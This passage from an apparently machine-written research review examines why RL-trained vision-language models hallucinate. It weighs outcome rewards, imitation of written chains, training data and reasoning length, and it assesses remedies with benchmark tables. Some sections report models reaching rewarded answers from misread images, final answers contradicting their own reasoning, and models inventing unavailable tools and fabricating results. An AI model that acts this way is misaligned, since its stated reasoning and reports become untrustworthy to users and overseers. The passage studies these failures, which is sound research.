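The models that write more also use a smaller share of the facts they state. A fact can fail the test because the model never uses it, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that long reasoning loses track of correct perceptions. Multiplying the two percentages shows that all five models both state and faithfully use about 37% to 41% of the facts. Vision-SR1 and Vision-R1 may mostly be stating additional facts that they don't use. Counting contradicted facts separately would settle this.

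*Faithful-MR1* also concludes that faithful use affects accuracy more directly than perception does. The table offers limited support for that, because the base model and the VPPO model score almost the same on both measures of how they handle visual facts, yet their accuracy differs by 15 points. Something else, such as better mathematics or a more reliable answer format, must account for most of the gap.

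### Errors at a few uncertain points

Other work suggests that the risk is concentrated at certain points in the chain. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* studied samples of 700 questions from RealWorldQA and 1,000 from MathVista. The model's uncertainty about the next token peaked at words like "However", and its attention to the image was weak there. In layers 11 to 20, the model attended more to the image when producing tokens that the image supported than when producing hallucinated ones.

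This is a local version of the attention account, in which attention to the image drops just when it matters most. But a word like "However" doesn't describe anything in the picture, so low attention to the image would be expected there. A fairer test would compare true and false statements that follow the same kind of word.

The model rarely recovered by itself. It paused to reflect in only 4 of 63 cases, and when the researchers prompted it to reflect, it corrected itself in 8 of 72. In one plotted example, the model's attention to the image didn't rise after it wrote "Let me check". That seems to conflict with the immediate rise Tian and colleagues saw after inserting similar sentences. But each observation comes from a plotted example, and a phrase the model writes itself may work differently from an inserted one.

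Ma and colleagues doubt that fading attention to the image distinguishes reasoning models, because researchers had already documented it in ordinary vision-language models. They instead compared types of reasoning step. GPT-5 labelled segments of R1-OneVision-7B's reasoning as associative or normal, and three annotators checked the labels. Hallucinations were about five times as frequent in the associative segments as in the normal ones.

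Part of that difference may come from defining an associative step as one that goes beyond what is visible. A labeller who can see that the image doesn't support a claim may be more inclined to call it associative. Labelling the text without the image would avoid this.

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* reports that correct responses were more uncertain on average than wrong ones throughout the chain, so uncertainty in general can't be the problem. In a sample of 1,228 responses, the hallucinated ones had both longer confident stretches and more frequent sudden jumps in uncertainty than the correct ones. Their longest confident stretch averaged 21.4 tokens, against 17.6 in correct responses, and jumps occurred at 10.1% of tokens, against 8.5%.

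The longest stretch tends to be longer in longer responses anyway, so the first difference could be a by-product of length. The second difference is in a rate, which avoids that problem, but it is too small to identify individual bad responses reliably.

If most of the hallucination risk comes from turning points and associative steps, errors could increase as these steps accumulate, even if the model's use of the image never weakened. Comparing chains of equal length with different numbers of such steps would show whether length itself adds any risk.

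## Does rewarding only the final answer cause the extra hallucination?

Experiments so far mostly suggest that rewarding only the final answer does little to improve perception, not that it makes perception worse. Several papers attribute the extra errors to this outcome reward, because a response that misreads the image but ends correctly gets the same reward as one that reads it accurately. Such responses do occur, but other parts of the training, especially supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, may cause more of the extra errors.

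### How training can reinforce a misreading

In the earlier GRPO example, two of five sampled responses are correct, and every token in them has an advantage of about +1.22. Suppose one of the two includes the miscount from the mug example, one blue mug instead of two. The tokens in that sentence have the same advantage, so training makes the model more likely to write it again.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, express the problem as a formula. They split a response into a description of the image, d, and the reasoning that follows, r. With v for the image, q for the question and R for the outcome reward, the direction in which training moves the model's weights is:

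E[ R × ( ∇ log π(d | q, v) + ∇ log π(r | d, q) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability, and E is an average over sampled responses. The same R multiplies both terms, so a correct answer reinforces the description whether or not the description is true. In this simplified formula, the reasoning depends only on the description and the question, but a real model can also use the image while it reasons.

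This shows that training can reinforce a misreading, but not that it does so on balance. The same miscount may appear in responses that end in a wrong answer, where it gets an advantage of −0.82. The table shows the total advantage for different versions of the example.

| Responses that contain the miscount | Sum of their advantages |
|---|---|
| One correct | +1.22 |
| One correct, one wrong | +0.41 |
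| One correct, two wrong | −0.41 |
| One correct, all three wrong | −1.22 |

In general, if m responses in a group contain a misreading, the sum is:

m × (accuracy of those m responses − accuracy of the whole group) / standard deviation

An outcome reward therefore encourages a misreading only if responses that contain it are correct more often than the group as a whole. Misreading an image usually makes a wrong answer more likely, so the reward should discourage most misreadings that affect the answer. If a misreading doesn't affect the answer, the advantages of responses that contain it cancel out on average, and training changes how often it occurs only by chance.

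The reward could still encourage hallucination when a false description tends to accompany the right answer. A model that always said a juice stall had cups would be right about most juice stalls. If the training questions rarely include exceptions, the model could earn more reward by guessing what is typical than by looking carefully at the image, because its perception is imperfect.

GRPO could also increase errors by lengthening the reasoning chain. In the version Lu and colleagues describe, the update divides each response's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong 400-token response therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token of a wrong 100-token response. This may favour long wrong answers, and longer chains leave more room for false statements about the image. The DAPO variant avoids this problem by weighting all tokens equally.

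### Right answers from wrong descriptions

*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows two MathVerse problems that a GRPO-trained model answered correctly after misreading the figure. In one, it read expressions for side lengths as angles. In the other, it misidentified a three-dimensional shape but still found the right formula. The model gave these responses during testing, but in training they would have earned the full accuracy reward.

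Sometimes the model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO and found that their answers became more accurate but agreed less often with the reasoning before them. In an example from the paper's supplementary material, the model has to count the curtains in a room. Its reasoning concludes, after checking, that there is one, but it then chooses the option for two, which is correct.

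In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such mismatches are. They trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial, mathematical and puzzle questions, using GRPO with the usual accuracy and format rewards. They then collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training and used GPT-5 to judge whether each chain led to the answer that followed it. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more frequent. When the chain and the answer disagreed, the answer was more often the correct one. After training, they disagreed in 8% to 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, depending on the benchmark.

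A mismatch isn't necessarily a visual hallucination, since the chain may contain an arithmetic mistake. But the finding matters for the formula above because a misreading in the chain doesn't lower the response's accuracy when the answer doesn't depend on the chain. The reward therefore doesn't discourage the misreading. This suggests that outcome training may gradually stop correcting the chain rather than push it towards errors.

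Jiang and colleagues also tested how often an untrained model can be right without the correct image. They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B had answered correctly, swapped in an unrelated image and generated new responses. Between 22% and 28% of the answers were still correct. Guessing would give 25% on questions with four options, so the models weren't necessarily using hints in the text. The result does show that an outcome reward can often reward answers that don't depend on the image.

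A second measurement suggests that most misreadings do have consequences. Jiang and colleagues kept the models' responses fixed and measured how much less probable the text became when they hid part of the context. Hiding the image made an average token about 18% to 25% less probable in the description, but only 1% to 4% less probable in the reasoning. Removing the description made an average token in the reasoning 13% to 24% less probable. The reasoning therefore depends mostly on what the model has written about the image, so a false description will often lead to faulty reasoning. In those cases the outcome reward discourages the misreading.

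### Training without the right image

If reinforcing false descriptions did serious damage, the damage should be greatest when every description is false. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, created roughly this situation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B with GRPO on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 geometry problems for training, and spoiled the data in three ways:

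- They replaced every image with a blank one.
- They replaced every image with a random one from the same dataset.
- They kept the images but removed the text of the problems.

When the image is blank, any reasoning chain that describes the figure has to make it up or infer it from the text. A response still earned the reward if its final answer was correct. All the models were then tested on four mathematical benchmarks with normal images and text. The table shows their average scores.

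| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| GRPO, normal data | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| GRPO, blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| GRPO, random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| GRPO, text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Training on blank images gave about half of the normal gain for the 3B model and about 86% for the 7B model. For the 7B model, random images gave a slightly larger gain than the correct ones, though a difference of 0.7 points between single training runs could easily be chance.

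The result extended beyond Geometry3K. On MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, blank images gave 83% of the normal gain at 3B and 88% at 7B. On CLEVR, a dataset of questions about simple objects, they gave 72% of the normal gain at 3B and slightly more than the normal gain at 7B.

A model can learn from geometry problems without figures because it still gets some of them right. The base models correctly answered 7.6% of Geometry3K problems without figures at 3B and 9.7% at 7B. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question, so if every question had a 9.7% success rate, about 40% of the groups would contain at least one correct answer. A lone correct response also gets the largest advantage possible in a group of five. The successes probably cluster on easier questions, which would make the true share of groups with a correct answer lower, but it was evidently enough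 for the models to learn.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced the sound reasoning in some of these lucky responses and discouraged most of the invented figures because they led to wrong answers. This fits the formula above. They also conclude that GRPO mainly strengthens the underlying language model's reasoning and makes little use of the training images. Scores on MathVerse, which sorts problems by how much of the information is in the text, support this. Normal training raised the 7B model's score by 5 points on the problems with the most text, but by only 1 to 2 points on those with less.

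The stronger conclusion, that training makes models rely more on text and less on images, doesn't fit other results from Zhang and colleagues. They also tested the models with blank images to see how much accuracy depended on the picture.

| Model | Normal images | Blank images | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 | 40% |
| 3B, normal GRPO | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 | 42% |
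| 3B, blank-image GRPO | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 | 40% |
| 7B base | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 | 43% |
| 7B, normal GRPO | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 | 43% |
| 7B, blank-image GRPO | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 | 41% |

The normally trained models lost slightly more points than their base models when the images were removed. If training had taught them to ignore images, they should have lost fewer. They also had higher scores with images, and as a share of those scores, the losses were nearly the same before and after training. Even the models trained only on blank images depended on real ones about as much as before training.

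This is good evidence that outcome training doesn't make models stop using the image on mathematical problems. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the experiments scored only the answers, and a model can depend on an image as much as before but misread it more often. Nobody graded the descriptions that the blank-trained models wrote when given a real image. Grading them would be the most direct test of whether rewarding invented descriptions teaches a model to invent.

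### Little improvement or actual harm?

In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the types of error a model made before and after outcome training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 39,000 questions, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the mathematical benchmark WeMath. GPT-5.1 assigned each wrong answer to one category, such as perception or reasoning. Training reduced perception errors by 7.6% and reasoning errors by much more. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared reward, which doesn't identify which part of a failed response was wrong.

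The number of perception errors fell after training, although people often cite results like this as evidence that outcome rewards harm perception. If a model makes 100 perception errors before training and 92 afterwards, the training has failed to fix most of them, and perception may well be the main remaining obstacle to higher scores, but training hasn't made perception worse. Reasoning-trained models misdescribe images more often than their base models, and a reward that merely neglects perception wouldn't explain this increase because it would leave the error rate where it was.

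However, the count covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out the cases the credit-assignment argument is about, in which a response misreads the figure but reaches the right answer by luck. These cases could have become more common even as perception errors among the wrong answers fell. Giving each failure only one category could also make the improvement in perception look smaller than it was. If a response contained both a misreading and a bad inference, and GPT-5.1 had labelled it a reasoning error, fixing only the inference would turn it into a perception error.

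Other scores from the same kind of training are mixed. On MMStar, which depends more on vision, Miao and colleagues' GRPO models gained 1.9 points at 3B and lost 0.2 points, about three questions out of 1,500, at 7B. Scores on MMStar and HallusionBench rose in Tian and colleagues' GRPO runs.

The clearest loss is in Jiang and colleagues' results for NaturalBench, a set of natural images and questions that models tend to get wrong. After GRPO, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 74.1 to 63.6, while the 7B model lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.1. Part of the fall may come from the prompt, because the base models answered with the benchmark's default prompt, while the trained ones had to describe the image and then reason in a set format. But a 3B model that Jiang and colleagues trained with the same prompts and the same outcome reward, spread differently over the tokens, scored 74.8,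 so the format alone doesn't force the score down. This is one benchmark and one small model, but it's the best evidence here that standard GRPO can make perception worse.

### Imitating written reasoning

Liu and colleagues found that the base model did best on four perception benchmarks, RL-only models came next, and SFT+RL models, which first learn from written examples, did worst. Both RL-only and SFT+RL training use outcome rewards, so the reward can't explain why the SFT+RL models did worse than the RL-only ones.

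Imitation can be expected to do harm because the model has to reproduce every detail of an example, including details its vision encoder may not pick up. Vision-R1, for instance, learned from chains its developers generated with DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that had to work from descriptions of the images. A model that learns to write "the small label reads 40" without being able to read the label may be learning to write confident descriptions of things it can't see. This is only a conjecture, but outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't have the same problem, because it trains the model on descriptions it produced itself.

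*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides more general evidence from language models and robotics models. When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's output probabilities on the new task from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it.

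If perception is one of the abilities that models forget, this predicts the order that Liu and colleagues found. It doesn't imply that reinforcement learning does no harm, and the study didn't test vision-language models.

The comparison between the two routes is weaker than it looks because it uses finished models from different developers. Only three of the nine models in Liu and colleagues' RH-Bench results went through supervised fine-tuning first. The table averages each group's scores.

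| Group | Models | Perception accuracy (%) | Mean tokens, perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, RL-only | 2 | 50.8 | 127 |
| 3B, SFT+RL | 1 | 50.6 | 134 |
| 7B, RL-only | 4 | 62.0 | 120 |
| 7B, SFT+RL | 2 | 57.5 | 175 |

At 3B there is no difference between the SFT+RL and RL-only models. At 7B the SFT+RL models are 4.5 points behind, but their chains are also almost 50% longer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the SFT+RL model OpenVLThinker reasons at length about a photograph of a shoe and wrongly infers that it is already tied, while the RL-only model Ocean-R1 writes less and answers correctly. The written examples used for fine-tuning may have done harm mainly by teaching the model to write more. Separating the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of length would require fine-tuning one model on short chains and another on long ones.

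Imitation also can't explain the whole gap, because the models trained only with RL still scored below their base models. That part of the gap must have another cause, which could be the reward, the training questions or the practice of writing out a chain of reasoning.

### Training mostly on mathematics

Another possible cause is the choice of training questions. Developers like mathematical problems because a program can check the answers. A model trained mainly on the diagrams in these problems, and on few photographs, might get worse at describing photographs.

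Rewarding only the final answer could improve perception or do little for it, depending on the training questions. For a question like "How many people are in the picture?", an outcome reward is close to a reward for accurate perception, but for an algebra problem that happens to include a figure, it mostly rewards algebra.

Liu and colleagues looked for a pattern in how much perception data each developer had used. R1-OneVision had 80,000 perception examples, more than any other model, and the lowest perception score of the six 7B models. That could be because of its supervised fine-tuning. The four RL-only 7B models allow a somewhat fairer comparison:

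| Model | Perception examples | Reasoning examples | Perception accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | 62,000 | 8,000 | 63.3 |
| Ocean-R1 | 20,000 | 63,000 | 62.3 |
| MM-Eureka | None listed | 15,000 | 62.0 |
| MM-R1 | None listed | 6,000 | 60.3 |

The models rank in the order the explanation predicts, but their scores span only three points on a 500-question test, so the order could be due to chance. If a lack of perception data were the main cause, MM-Eureka and MM-R1 should score far below ThinkLite-VL. LLM-R1 has the lowest score among the 3B models, despite having 65,000 perception examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the amount, but their figures hardly establish even that, because the developers also used different training methods.

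### Reasoning itself

Writing out a chain of reasoning might cause errors no matter how the model learned to do it. In *ReactBench*, step-by-step prompting alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score.

The best experiment on this question used text-only models. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a particular place, and withheld the tool. The model should say that it can't help. It has hallucinated if, for example, it invents a clock function and reports the time.

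Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. The data, reward function and settings were the same.

| Model | Hallucination with no tool available (%) | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
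| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The same reward had a modest effect on hallucination without reasoning and a far larger one with it, which is hard to explain if the reward alone is the cause. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, so its behaviour had changed more. A fairer test would compare the two models when they earn equal reward, perhaps by using an earlier checkpoint of the one that reasoned. The experiment also lacks a test of the untrained model reasoning before it acts, which would show how much of the rise in hallucination depends on training.

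Other methods of adding reasoning also increased tool hallucination. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without tools, raised it too, so the model wasn't just learning to call tools at every opportunity. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs hallucinated far more than ordinary instruction-tuned models. In the Qwen2.5-7B comparison with no tool available, the rates were 74.3% and 34.8%, respectively.

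Switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models also raised the rate, but usually by much less. With no tool available, it rose from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8B model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32B model. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% in the 8B model and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the 32B model. Switching the mode on doesn't change the weights, but Qwen3's developers had trained the models to reason in that mode, so this isn't quite the same as prompting an ordinary model to reason.

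These results can't show how often reasoning causes visual errors, because inventing a tool is very different from miscounting people on a beach. In both cases, though, the model fills a gap with something plausible.

The closest visual evidence is less dramatic. Zhao and colleagues gave five spatial tests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five models that other groups had trained from it. Each trained model answered once after its usual reasoning and once after a short dummy chain containing an instruction to give the final answer. The trained models scored below the base model in 17 of 25 comparisons with reasoning and in 16 of 25 without it.

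On one small test of about 310 questions, skipping the reasoning raised two models' scores by 5 to 6 points. On the other four tests, the average change was less than 0.1 points. If writing out the reasoning had been the main problem, skipping it should have removed most of the deficits.

Video-R1 and Vision-R1 scored about five to six points below the base model on CV-Bench, a 2,638-question test of counting, depth and spatial relations, both with and without reasoning. That gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests that training caused a lasting change, though the unfamiliar dummy chain might have had some effect. Both models had supervised fine-tuning on large sets of written chains before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues describe SpaceR and VLAA-Thinker in their supplementary material as having had supervised fine-tuning too, but these models came within two points of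 the base model on the same test, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect.

### How the explanations compare

None of the proposed causes predicts all of the results, and several could operate together.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards reinforce lucky misreadings | The same model misreads images more after outcome training, especially if the training images are useless | Misreadings with correct answers do occur. Perception errors among wrong answers fell by 7.6% on WeMath. NaturalBench scores fell sharply at 3B but hardly at 7B. Blank-image training still raised mathematics scores. |
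| Outcome rewards neglect perception | Reasoning improves much more than perception, which stays about the same | This fits WeMath and the MathVerse gains. It doesn't explain why trained models do worse than their base models. |
| Models imitate written chains | SFT+RL models do worse than RL-only models, which match the base model | SFT+RL models did worse at 7B, but RL-only models also trailed the base model. |
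| Training data is mostly mathematical | Models with more perception data misread less | Liu and colleagues' figures show no clear relation. |
| Reasoning itself causes errors | The same model does worse when it reasons and recovers when it doesn't | Prompted reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on *ReactBench*. Skipping the reasoning made little difference for trained models on four of five spatial tests. |

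### An experiment that could separate them

One group could test these causes separately by training the same base model several times and changing one thing in each run. The standard run would start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, use mathematical questions and an outcome reward, and have the model write a chain before each answer. The other runs would differ as follows:

| Run | Change from the standard run | What it would test |
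|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The model answers without a chain during training | Whether reasoning has to be part of the training |
| Mixed images | Half of the questions are about photographs | Whether mathematical data is to blame |
| Written chains first | Supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning | Whether imitation adds errors |
| Misreadings removed | Correct responses that misdescribe the image get an advantage of zero | Whether reinforcing lucky misreadings adds errors |
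| Random removal | The same number of correct responses, chosen at random, get an advantage of zero | Whether any effect of the previous run comes only from having fewer rewarded responses |

The comparison between the last two runs matters most for the credit-assignment argument. If removing lucky misreadings lowered the hallucination rate and random removal didn't, the reward would be at least partly responsible. If neither kind of removal changed the rate but the answer-only model stayed as accurate as the base model, training the model to reason would be the better explanation.

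Every model, including the base model, should then describe the same new images with and without a chain, and the researchers should grade each perception step as Uppaal and colleagues did. To detect a rise in the error rate from 8% to 10% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 3,200 perception steps from each model. That is a little over a thousand chains at three steps per chain, and more if errors cluster. They would also need to repeat each run with different random seeds, because differences of a point or two between single runs mean little.

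Another test needs no new training. Anyone who has saved the responses from a GRPO run could have a judge mark the misreadings, then check whether responses with misreadings were correct more or less often than the others in their group. If they were correct less often, the reward discouraged misreadings on average, and the extra hallucination must have another cause.

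## What reduces the errors, and what does that show about their cause?

Rewarding a model for perceiving the image correctly, as well as for its final answer, raises average accuracy by about three to four points over plain GRPO on the same data. This suggests that rewarding only the final answer leaves much perceptual ability untrained. The gain is weaker evidence that models lose visual information during long reasoning, because the remedy tested in most detail helps short reasoning chains as much as long ones.

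A remedy can reduce errors for reasons other than the ones that led people to try it, so the most useful results for identifying the cause are those where competing explanations predict different gains.

### Testing perception partway through the chain

Tian and colleagues designed Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO) to counter visual forgetting. It turns their earlier test with true and false statements into a perception reward, which it adds to GRPO:

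1. Before training, GPT-5 writes 20 claims about each training image, ten true and ten false.
2. During training, the model samples five responses to each question.
3. The software picks 20 random points in each response and makes the model judge a claim at each one, from the image and the text so far.
4. The model earns credit for each correct verdict, with later points counting for more. If the final answer is correct, the software adds this credit to the response's reward.

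Let a_k be the position of the k-th point, T the length of the response, and s_k 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The weights and rewards are:

w_k = exp(1.5 × a_k / T)

R_perc = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

R = R_acc + R_fmt + 0.1 × R_perc (the last term only if the answer is correct)

A verdict at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Giving the perception reward only for correct answers stops the model from getting it with trivially short chains. Each verdict takes a single token, so training took only about half an hour longer than the 19 hours for plain GRPO.

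The perception reward can determine the whole update, even with its factor of 0.1. If all five responses to an easy question are correct, the question gives plain GRPO no learning signal. Under VAPO, the responses still differ in perception reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. For example, perception scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give advantages ranging from +1.37 to −1.57.

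The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for two models trained from it on the same 39,000 questions.

| Benchmark | Base | GRPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 50.0 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| MMStar | 54.9 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 55.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Average of six mathematical benchmarks | 40.1 | 46.1 | 51.1 |

Compared with plain GRPO trained on the same data, VAPO gained 5.0 points on the mathematical benchmarks and only 3.5 on the general ones. Vision-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison, averaged 49.1 on the mathematical benchmarks and 59.9 on the general ones. VAPO's lead over Vision-R1 is larger on the general benchmarks, and Tian and colleagues conclude that their method is particularly effective on vision-intensive tasks. But Vision-R1 was trained on different data, and much more of it.

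Mathematical problems also require the model to read a figure, so better perception could explain both gains. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that outcome training harms performance mainly on vision-heavy questions.

### Does VAPO work by preventing forgetting?

Tian and colleagues split the benchmark questions by the length of the VAPO model's responses and varied the number of claims per response. Going from one claim to 20 raised accuracy by 4.8 points on questions with responses under 300 tokens and by 4.5 points on those with longer ones. If models forget the image as they write, training against forgetting should have helped more on the questions with longer responses. VAPO's responses averaged 284 tokens and Vision-R1's 291, so VAPO didn't work by shortening the reasoning.

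Forgetting also predicts that claims late in the chain should matter most. To test this, the researchers trained several versions on 5,000 questions and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 49.0 |
| VAPO, claims only in the first 60% of the chain | 51.8 |
| VAPO, claims only in the last 60% | 52.4 |
| VAPO, claims at random points throughout | 52.5 |

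Late claims did slightly better, but early claims alone produced 80% of the full gain. The 0.6-point difference between them could be due to chance, and the early and late ranges overlap in the middle of the chain, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

One result fits the forgetting account better. Showing the image again during reasoning improved other models by about 1.5 points but made no difference to the VAPO model. VAPO and showing the image again may therefore correct the same weakness, although that weakness could be a general underuse of the image rather than a loss that builds up over time.

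Other experiments rule out some simpler explanations for the gain. In the same 5,000-question setting, claims that depended on outside knowledge or logic instead of visual details raised the average only to 49.8, so extra learning from easy questions can't account for much of the gain. Turning claims into ordinary training questions raised the average to 49.3, while using the same number of claims as checks during reasoning raised it to 51.0. When the model wrote its own claims, it still averaged 51.9, so VAPO doesn't depend on GPT-5's knowledge of the images.

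None of these experiments measured hallucination in the reasoning. VAPO doesn't check what the reasoning says about the image, and the claims it asks the model to judge often concern details unrelated to the question. A response could misread the one angle that matters, reach the right answer by luck, and still earn the full perception reward for judging other details correctly. Grading the perception steps in the model's reasoning would show whether the model also makes fewer false statements about the image.

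Tian and colleagues rewarded attention to the image throughout the response and gained almost nothing. *Faithful-MR1* tests a narrower version of the attention account by focusing on the tokens that depend on the image. It identifies them by hiding the relevant part of the image and finding which tokens' predicted probabilities change. A correct response earns extra reward if those tokens attend to the image more than twice as much as the others do.

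With this reward and a preliminary stage of supervised training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9 for plain GRPO on the same 19,200 examples. The attention reward accounted for 2.1 points of the difference. This suggests that the timing of a model's attention to the image matters more than the total amount.

But the full method added little on HallusionBench, the one benchmark aimed at hallucination. The base model scored 65.0, plain GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward scored 69.3, and the full method scored 69.8, so the outcome reward alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

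### Separate rewards for describing and solving

According to the credit-assignment explanation, the errors arise because perception and reasoning share a single reward. Miao and colleagues tested a way to separate the two, called Perception-Reasoning Co-evolution (PRCO). One model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The observer describes the visual evidence relevant to the question, and the solver uses that description to help answer it.

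For each question, the observer writes four descriptions, and the solver gives eight answers based on each. A description's reward is the share of its eight answers that are correct, or zero if another language model finds that the description gives away the answer. The solver earns reward for correct answers and for following the format. Training compares descriptions only with other descriptions, and answers only with other answers to the same description. For the first 40 of 200 training steps, the solver doesn't receive the image, so it has to rely on the observer's description.

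The observer's reward, like an ordinary outcome reward, discourages only misreadings that affect the answer, so a response with the miscount from the earlier mug example could still receive full reward.

After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 39.2% fewer perception errors on WeMath than before, while plain GRPO reduced them by 7.6%. Reasoning errors fell by 23.8%. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 49.6%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO, and the MMStar score was 67.8, compared with 64.1.

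The ablations don't support crediting the observer's reward for all of this improvement. When Miao and colleagues kept both roles but trained only on the solver's answers, the average was still 48.2%, so about two-thirds of the lead over GRPO didn't require a reward for perception. PRCO differs from GRPO in other ways that could help. For example, it trains the solver preferentially on descriptions that led to both right and wrong answers, so fewer groups of answers contribute nothing to training.

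The observer's reward added 1.4 points for the 7B model and 1.0 for the 3B model. The error counts cover only the complete method, so they don't show how much of the 39.2% reduction came from this reward.

### Answering from the description alone

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of a model's perception. Its vision-language model writes alternating blocks of visual facts and reasoning. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, then receives the question and the visual facts, without the image or the reasoning. If the text-only model answers correctly, the vision-language model receives a perception reward.

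The method, called MoCA, also uses this result to help judge whether the visual facts are at fault when the vision-language model's answer is wrong. If the text-only model answered correctly, the visual facts were probably adequate, so training reduces the penalty on them. Training increases the penalty if the text-only model also failed.

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data. The first three benchmarks test perception, including small details and infographics, and the last two test reasoning.

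| Training | V* | HRBench | InfoVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.4 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 79.7 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Perception reward added | 83.1 | 72.5 | 84.3 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| Perception reward and separate blame | 86.6 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

The full method beat the outcome reward by 4 to 7 points on the perception tests and scored almost the same on the reasoning tests. About half of the perception gain came from assigning blame for errors separately to perception and reasoning. Among these remedies, this one provides the best evidence that a shared reward undertrains perception.

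The same table is evidence against the stronger claim that outcome rewards damage perception. With an outcome reward alone, the model improved on all three perception tests, including by 8.3 points on V*. The training data included many questions about fine visual detail, which a model can rarely answer without reading the image correctly. The choice of training questions may therefore matter as much as the form of the reward.

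The text-only test is a reasonable but imperfect measure of perception. Its result matched the majority judgment of three human annotators on 86% of 979 examples. It passed 44 of the 339 descriptions that the annotators considered insufficient. A sufficient description can also contain false statements that don't affect the answer. A description that just states the answer would pass too, and PRCO's leak check addresses this problem.

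### Rewarding true descriptions

In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded accurate descriptions. They trained models to describe 10,000 photographs whose objects were labelled. The reward fell if a description mentioned an object that wasn't in the labels, or left out objects that the original model would have mentioned. Without the second penalty, a model could avoid hallucinations by saying very little.

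One model was trained with plain GRPO and this reward. SARGO uses the same reward but divides it unevenly among the tokens. The model computes the probability of each token twice, once as usual and once with the object labels and reference captions in its prompt. Tokens that become more likely with this information are rewarded more in a good description and penalized less in a bad one.

| Measure for Qwen3-VL-4B (%) | Original | GRPO | SARGO |
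|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object | 55.0 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| Share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Share of sentences with a hallucination | 34.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| Share of real objects mentioned | 75.7 | 75.3 | 75.9 |

GRPO reduced two of the three hallucination measures once the reward depended on whether the description was true, so the algorithm doesn't inevitably increase hallucination. SARGO's further gains are consistent with the criticism that GRPO gives true and false sentences the same credit. However, SARGO also uses information from the reference captions that the reward doesn't, which may explain part of its advantage.

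These models wrote descriptions rather than chains of reasoning. Applying the method to reasoning would require labels for the details that each question depends on, and those labels are harder to obtain than lists of objects.

### Rewriting false steps

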